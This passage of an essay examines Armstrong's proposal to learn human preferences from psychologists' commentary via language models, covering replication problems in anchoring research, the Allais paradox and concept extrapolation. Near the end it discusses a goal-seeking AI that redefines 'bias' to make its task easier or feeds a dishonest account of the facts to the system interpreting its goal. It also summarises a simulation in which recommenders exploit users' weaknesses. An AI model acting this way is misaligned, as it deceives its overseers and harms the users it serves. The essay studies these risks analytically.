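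Part of the Centaur project comes close. The team used data from an experiment in which people chose between two products based on ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. They gave the data to DeepSeek-R1, a language model trained to reason before answering, and asked it to explain the participants' behaviour. One of its explanations was that people chose the product with more positive ratings and, in a tie, followed the most reliable expert. The researchers turned this into a formal model, which fitted the choices better than any of the three strategies in the original study.

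The model still fitted people's choices less well than Centaur did, so the researchers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted. In those cases, people chose the product that a more reliable expert favoured, even when the other product had more positive ratings. The researchers then replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, and the new model matched Centaur while remaining easy to understand.

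So a language model can write a useful interpretation of an experiment, at least when people pick the best of several attempts and improve it. But this interpretation describes only the planner. The participants had already been told what to aim for, and DeepSeek-R1 did not have to judge whether ignoring a reliable expert was a mistake. Armstrong's commentary would also need that judgement.

The later researchers seem to have reached this area independently of Armstrong. Liu and colleagues do not cite him, and he is not in the main reference list of the Centaur paper. The two papers share two authors, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths, and both papers belong to cognitive science, where predicting and explaining choices are long-standing aims.

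Anyone who did run Armstrong's test would have to deal with contamination, because a model's training data may already contain the answers. Ariely and colleagues published their anchoring experiment in 2003, and many people, including Armstrong, have described it since. A model that calls the effect of the social security numbers irrational may be recalling one of those descriptions. GPT-3's first answer about Kasparov shows how easily this happens, since it called him a world-renowned grandmaster, which the prompt had not mentioned. Armstrong wanted models to use background knowledge this way, but it makes their judgement of a famous case a poor guide to how they would judge an unfamiliar one.

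Researchers have found ways around the problem. Liu and colleagues split the ranking of 47 choices into pairs and shuffled the details so that a model could not simply repeat the published results. In the *Nature* study of survey experiments, GPT-4's predictions remained accurate for studies that had not been published or posted before its training data ended. TechRadar's *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses* describes a stricter design, in which GPT-4 predicted how 600 people would answer personality questions before any of them had answered.

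For commentary, the simplest source of new cases would be papers written after the model's training data ended, since these include the authors' interpretation. But they may not be new enough, because another anchoring study would read much like the old ones, and a model could write the right verdict just by recognising the type of study.

Invented experiments can separate the two abilities. Suppose a dealer who has just checked what the chocolates cost in the shops tells the bidder the number 80, and the bidder raises their bid from 20 to 35. The numbers are the same as before, but now it is reasonable for the bidder to be influenced by the 80. A model that has only learned to associate a number and a higher bid with anchoring would still call this a bias. An invented experiment has no authors to consult, so other people would have to provide the judgements to compare with the model's.

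## Are the authors' verdicts the right thing to learn?

A model that reproduced psychologists' commentary perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes. Their commentary on Armstrong's example, the experiment with social security numbers, may be mistaken, because other researchers have repeated the experiment several times and got very different results.

### Results that fail to replicate

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, ran four versions of the original experiment with students in Los Angeles. WTP (willingness to pay) is the most a person would pay for something, and WTA (willingness to accept) is the least they would sell it for. In the version closest to the original, 78 students priced six products after a computer gave them a random number. The correlations between number and price were all close to zero,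 compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original.

Two versions with selling prices gave correlations between −0.11 and 0.21, and a version with simple lotteries gave none above 0.08. Students with high numbers still asked for somewhat more than those with low numbers. In the first selling experiment the difference was usually 10% to 40%, whereas in the original study high numbers had doubled or tripled the prices. Fudenberg and colleagues concluded that anchoring is real but small.

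One possible explanation was that people find their social security number more meaningful than a number from a computer. In *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019) tested both kinds of number on 392 undergraduates, in classrooms and in a laboratory. They found strong anchoring throughout, near the middle of the range of earlier results. Neither the kind of number nor the setting explained why the earlier studies disagreed. They also mention that in 2014 Maniadis, Tufano and List failed to replicate another experiment by Ariely and colleagues, on payment for listening to unpleasant sounds.

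*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combines 53 studies of anchored prices and reports an average correlation of 0.27. The correlation was 0.21 when the anchor was openly random and 0.42 when it had some relevance, such as a price another person had paid. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger analysis of 2,601 effects on judgements of all kinds, reports a large effect overall, but a smaller one, or none, for random numbers.

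So anchoring on prices is weakest where it is most clearly a mistake. Another buyer's price is evidence of what a thing is worth, so moving towards it may be reasonable. Even anchoring on social security numbers is less clearly a mistake than it looks, since in two earlier experiments that Yoon and colleagues describe, 34% and 15% of participants said they considered the number informative. A model that learned "anchoring is a bias" from the famous experiment would mostly encounter anchoring on informative prices, where the effect is stronger and that verdict is least secure.

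Shaky findings like anchoring are common. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tried to replicate positive results from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. About half succeeded, both overall and among the 58 psychology papers. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The replications were large enough that they should nearly always have detected effects of the original size.

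A failed replication matters less for Armstrong's proposal than it seems to at first, because the results are part of the model's input. The model learns what psychologists would write *if* people with high numbers named high prices. Ariely and colleagues could have called the number irrelevant before running the experiment. A paper whose result fails to replicate is therefore rather like one of Armstrong's hypothetical papers, since it gives a real verdict on something that did not quite happen.

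Other parts of the commentary are less safe to learn from. Ariely and colleagues inferred from the size of the effect that their students had no personal values for ordinary products, or could not retrieve them. If the true effect is small, perhaps the students did know roughly what a keyboard was worth to them. A machine that overestimated the bias would also overcorrect for it. If the number a bidder hears gets only a twentieth of the weight in the bid, someone who offers 35 after hearing 80 values the chocolates at about 33, not 20.

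Selective publication is also a problem. In a sample of 200 papers that Tyner and colleagues checked, 90% of the claims were statistically significant. A model trained on such papers would get few examples of an irrelevant detail making no difference, and it might learn to find biases where there are none. The training set could include replications, which have their own commentary. Replications would help with wrong results but wouldn't correct wrong interpretations, because researchers can misread a result that replicates.

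### Disputed verdicts

The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices that people still disagree about. In the first, you can have $1 million for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, you can have an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million. Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

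Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, weights the value of each prize by its probability. Under this theory, no fixed values for the prizes can justify both choices. If winning nothing has a value of zero, taking the certain million implies that 0.11 times the value of $1 million is more than 0.10 times the value of $5 million, while the second choice implies that it is less.

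These people may not be making a mistake. Someone might take the certain million because they would never forgive themselves for losing it to a 1% chance. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Slovic and Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational choice in this problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. They also cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and evidence that question order affects how people assess their own values.

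These findings make it harder to treat one group's judgements as correct. Labels would reflect the culture and training of the people who wrote them, and perhaps what they had recently read.

Training on whole commentaries helps a little, because psychologists argue with each other in print. A model could learn that some of them call the Allais choices an error and others defend them, and could report the disagreement. This is better than a confident verdict, but a machine that has to choose between the certain million and the gamble on someone's behalf needs a further normative assumption about whose verdict counts. The natural choice would be to ask the person, but their answer depends on which arguments they have heard. Most cases are easier, since hardly anyone thinks a person's social security number should affect how much they pay for wine.

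Some psychologists raise a more general challenge, because they think many supposed biases are sensible ways of coping with limited time and brainpower. Gerd Gigerenzer is known for defending simple rules of thumb on these grounds. Thomas Griffiths and Falk Lieder developed a related idea called resource rationality, which counts people as rational if they make the best use of their limited capacity to think. On this view, the chocolate bidder might start at 80, adjust downwards, and stop at 35 because a better bid wouldn't be worth the extra thought.

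If that is right, it's unfair to call the bidder irrational, but that doesn't mean they want to pay 35. The extra 15 came from the number, not the chocolates, and a machine that can think for longer with almost no effort should finish the adjustment and bid 20. The effort of thinking belongs in the planner, so the reward function stays the same. Even if psychologists are wrong that the bid was irrational, they could still be right that the number was irrelevant, which is what a helper needs to know. The Allais choices are harder because the person may really care about avoiding regret.

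One commenter on *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences* suggested something close to replacing the psychologists' verdicts with resource rationality. The commenter's idea was that, because natural selection made people, a machine could assume that their rewards roughly track reproductive success and that their flawed planning was efficient in the environment that produced it. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a version of this idea in 2018. They thought it extremely difficult in practice, and objected that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's, an objection that gets some support from the popularity of contraception.

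*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a more modest use, as a constraint on the errors that a machine may attribute to people. This would presumably exclude the reversed account of the chocolate bidder, since someone trying to save mental effort would be unlikely to find the worst option every time. The constraint would still be a normative assumption, though it would take less text to state than a library of psychology papers.

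The same paper argues more broadly against treating preferences as the target at all. One of its authors is Matija Franklin, whose conversation with Armstrong and Gorman led to the 2021 proposal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, that some values have no common scale, and that preferences change over time and between contexts. A single reward function leaves most of this out. They instead want an AI system to follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and want the people it affects to negotiate those standards.

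This may change little for a machine that bids on chocolates. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learning rewards for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh their values against each other, and a bidder in an auction has to name one number anyway. Their argument seems strong for a general assistant, but it is mainly an argument against the last step of Armstrong's plan, where inverse reinforcement learning turns the judgements into a reward function.

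The step that trains a model on commentary is easier to defend. One alternative in the paper is to teach machines what evaluative concepts mean, and psychologists' commentary would be reasonable material for that, though it might be rather narrow. When a bidder offers less to a rude seller, "rude" both describes the seller and gives a reason for the lower bid. Labeling the bid a "bias" or a "preference" leaves out that reason.

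### Words and what they stand for

Armstrong raised his own reservation about relying on language models in the post where he tested GPT-3. An AI might write well about "human flourishing" without meaning what people mean by "human" or "flourishing". Nobody has a definition of either word that covers every future situation, so the AI would also have to extend the concepts to new cases roughly as people would.

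A commenter thought this would hardly be a problem for a capable enough model. People write that dogs are mammals more often than that dogs are reptiles because dogs are mammals, so the statistics of language contain a good deal of information about the world. Another commenter largely agreed, and pointed out that one version of GPT-3 was better at everyday physics than the video models of the time, but added that people use words like "flourishing" loosely.

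Armstrong replied that an accurate map of the world is not enough. An algorithm with a goal expressed in words can do better by letting the meanings of the words shift, because "ensure human flourishing" is much easier to achieve under some meanings than others. The same could happen to the words in psychology papers. A machine rewarded for satisfying people's preferences and ignoring their biases could earn more by classifying every preference that is hard to satisfy as a bias. For example, if it decided that wanting chocolate is weakness of will, it could bid nothing in the auction and still count the result as a success.

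The commenter answered that this happens only if the system pursuing the goal also controls the system that interprets it, and that language models have no goals of their own beyond predicting text. Developers now run language models as agents, so that separation is no longer automatic. Someone also replied in the thread that even if the two systems are separate, the one pursuing the goal could manipulate or fool the one interpreting it.

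Psychological commentary looks especially easy to manipulate in this way, since a system aiming for a low bid could mention the random number and leave out that these were the bidder's favourite chocolates. The commenter is probably right that a good language model has learned what "bias" means, but that does not protect it from a dishonest account of the facts.

For new situations, Armstrong proposes a research programme he calls concept extrapolation. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview, he defines it as extending a concept after the features it relied on have stopped occurring together. In his example, an AI gets its reward from pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" written on them. While the smiles and the word always occur together, the AI doesn't need to distinguish them. Once it can change the text, it could put "happy" on a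 picture of someone miserable. He wants the AI to detect that the features no longer match and to produce several candidates for what the reward was supposed to be about.

"Bias" may have the same problem, since a model could learn to recognise a familiar type of study instead of a mistake. Armstrong also observed in the interview that some concepts have one clear successor and others have several. The old idea of temperature, for instance, led to both a quantity in physics and the study of how warm people feel. "Bias" could mean failing to get what you want, or it could mean breaking the axioms of rational choice. Both meanings apply to the social security number example, but if someone dreads regret, their Allais choices can break the axioms and still get them what they want.

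Armstrong thought that concept extrapolation could also partly solve the grounding problem. An AI trained on videos of happy people might fill the universe with such videos, which fit its training data perfectly. But he expected an AI with a decent model of the world to find the next candidate, actual happy people, fairly easily, because they fit the videos far better than stock prices or the moons of Jupiter do. He said he believed this strongly but had not proved it.

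### Using biases against people

If all of this works and a machine learns exactly which of people's reactions are biases, it could exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, examined this danger with a simulated recommender system. Every day the system chooses one of 1,000 randomly generated videos for a user, and its only goal is to get the user to watch to the end.

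Each video has ten features. Five concern the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five concern irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliff-hangers. Each user has ten matching numbers. The chance that the user watches the whole video is e^(−a−b), where *a* is the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *b* is the squared distance between the video and the user's irrationalities. A close match on either makes the user more likely to watch, but only preferences affect how much good the video does. Watching it is worth 10 − 100*a*, and doing something else is worth zero.

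Two invented videos show what follows from these formulas:

| Video | *a* | *b* | Chance the user watches | Value if watched | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good documentary | 0.03 | 0.75 | 46% | +7 | +3.2 |
| Mediocre series full of cliff-hangers | 0.13 | 0.13 | 77% | −3 | −2.3 |

A system optimized for views picks the series, while one optimized for pleasing the user picks the documentary. The simulation gave much the same result over 150 users. A system with full information about the user got them to watch about 77% of the time, with an average reward to the user of about −2.4. An aligned system with the same information, which always chose the video the user would like best, got them to watch about 46% of the time, with an average reward of about +3.

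Several of these numbers depend on Gorman and Armstrong's choices. They treat preferences and irrationalities as equally powerful, and assume that users never notice they are being exploited. They also assume that exploiting a weakness does no harm in itself, which probably makes the system look better than it should. The minus sign depends on how good the user's alternatives are. If watching were worth 30 − 100*a*, so that even a fairly poor video beat the alternatives, the cliff-hangers in the table would come out slightly ahead, at 13.1 against 12.4. The simulation shows how a system could harm people by exploiting their biases, but not how often real systems do.

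Gorman and Armstrong do mention one field experiment with a similar problem. Its researchers found "negative engagement", clicks people made because they couldn't find what they were looking for. A system that maximised clicks would have made this worse.

They conclude that an AI should learn human values directly, instead of learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour. A system that knows only what people want has to offer them some of it to get its own way, whereas one that knows only their biases has to exploit those biases. By this reasoning, psychology papers seem close to the wrong material to learn from, because they describe behaviour and biases in detail and rarely report what any particular person wants.

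This is a problem for the 2021 proposal, but a smaller one than it seems. Gorman and Armstrong accept that a machine needs labelled normative assumptions to learn values, and psychologists' verdicts are one source of labels. A machine also probably could not learn only the values, because deciding that the taste of the chocolates reflects a preference and the number does not means identifying the number's influence as a bias. A large language model has also probably been trained on many descriptions of anchoring before anyone fine-tunes it.

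Withholding information from a system does not help for long in the simulation either. Of the four recommenders that maximise views, the one that starts with only the user's preferences does the least harm, but it learns the user's weaknesses from what they watch, and its recommendations get worse for them. All four drift towards the behaviour of the one that has full information. The aligned system has the same information but benefits its users because it has a different goal.

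The timing still matters, because Gorman and Armstrong expect programmers to revise the normative assumptions by trial and error, and the AI is not aligned until they finish. They also warn that a system could become more powerful quite suddenly if it worked out how to interpret data it had already collected. In one version of the simulation, the recommender learns one of the user's ten numbers each time the user rejects a video. It starts out no better than an uninformed system and soon performs almost as well as the fully informed one.

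A model trained on psychology papers could make a similar jump when someone connects its words to real people, because it could then recognise an actual bidder as well as one described in text.
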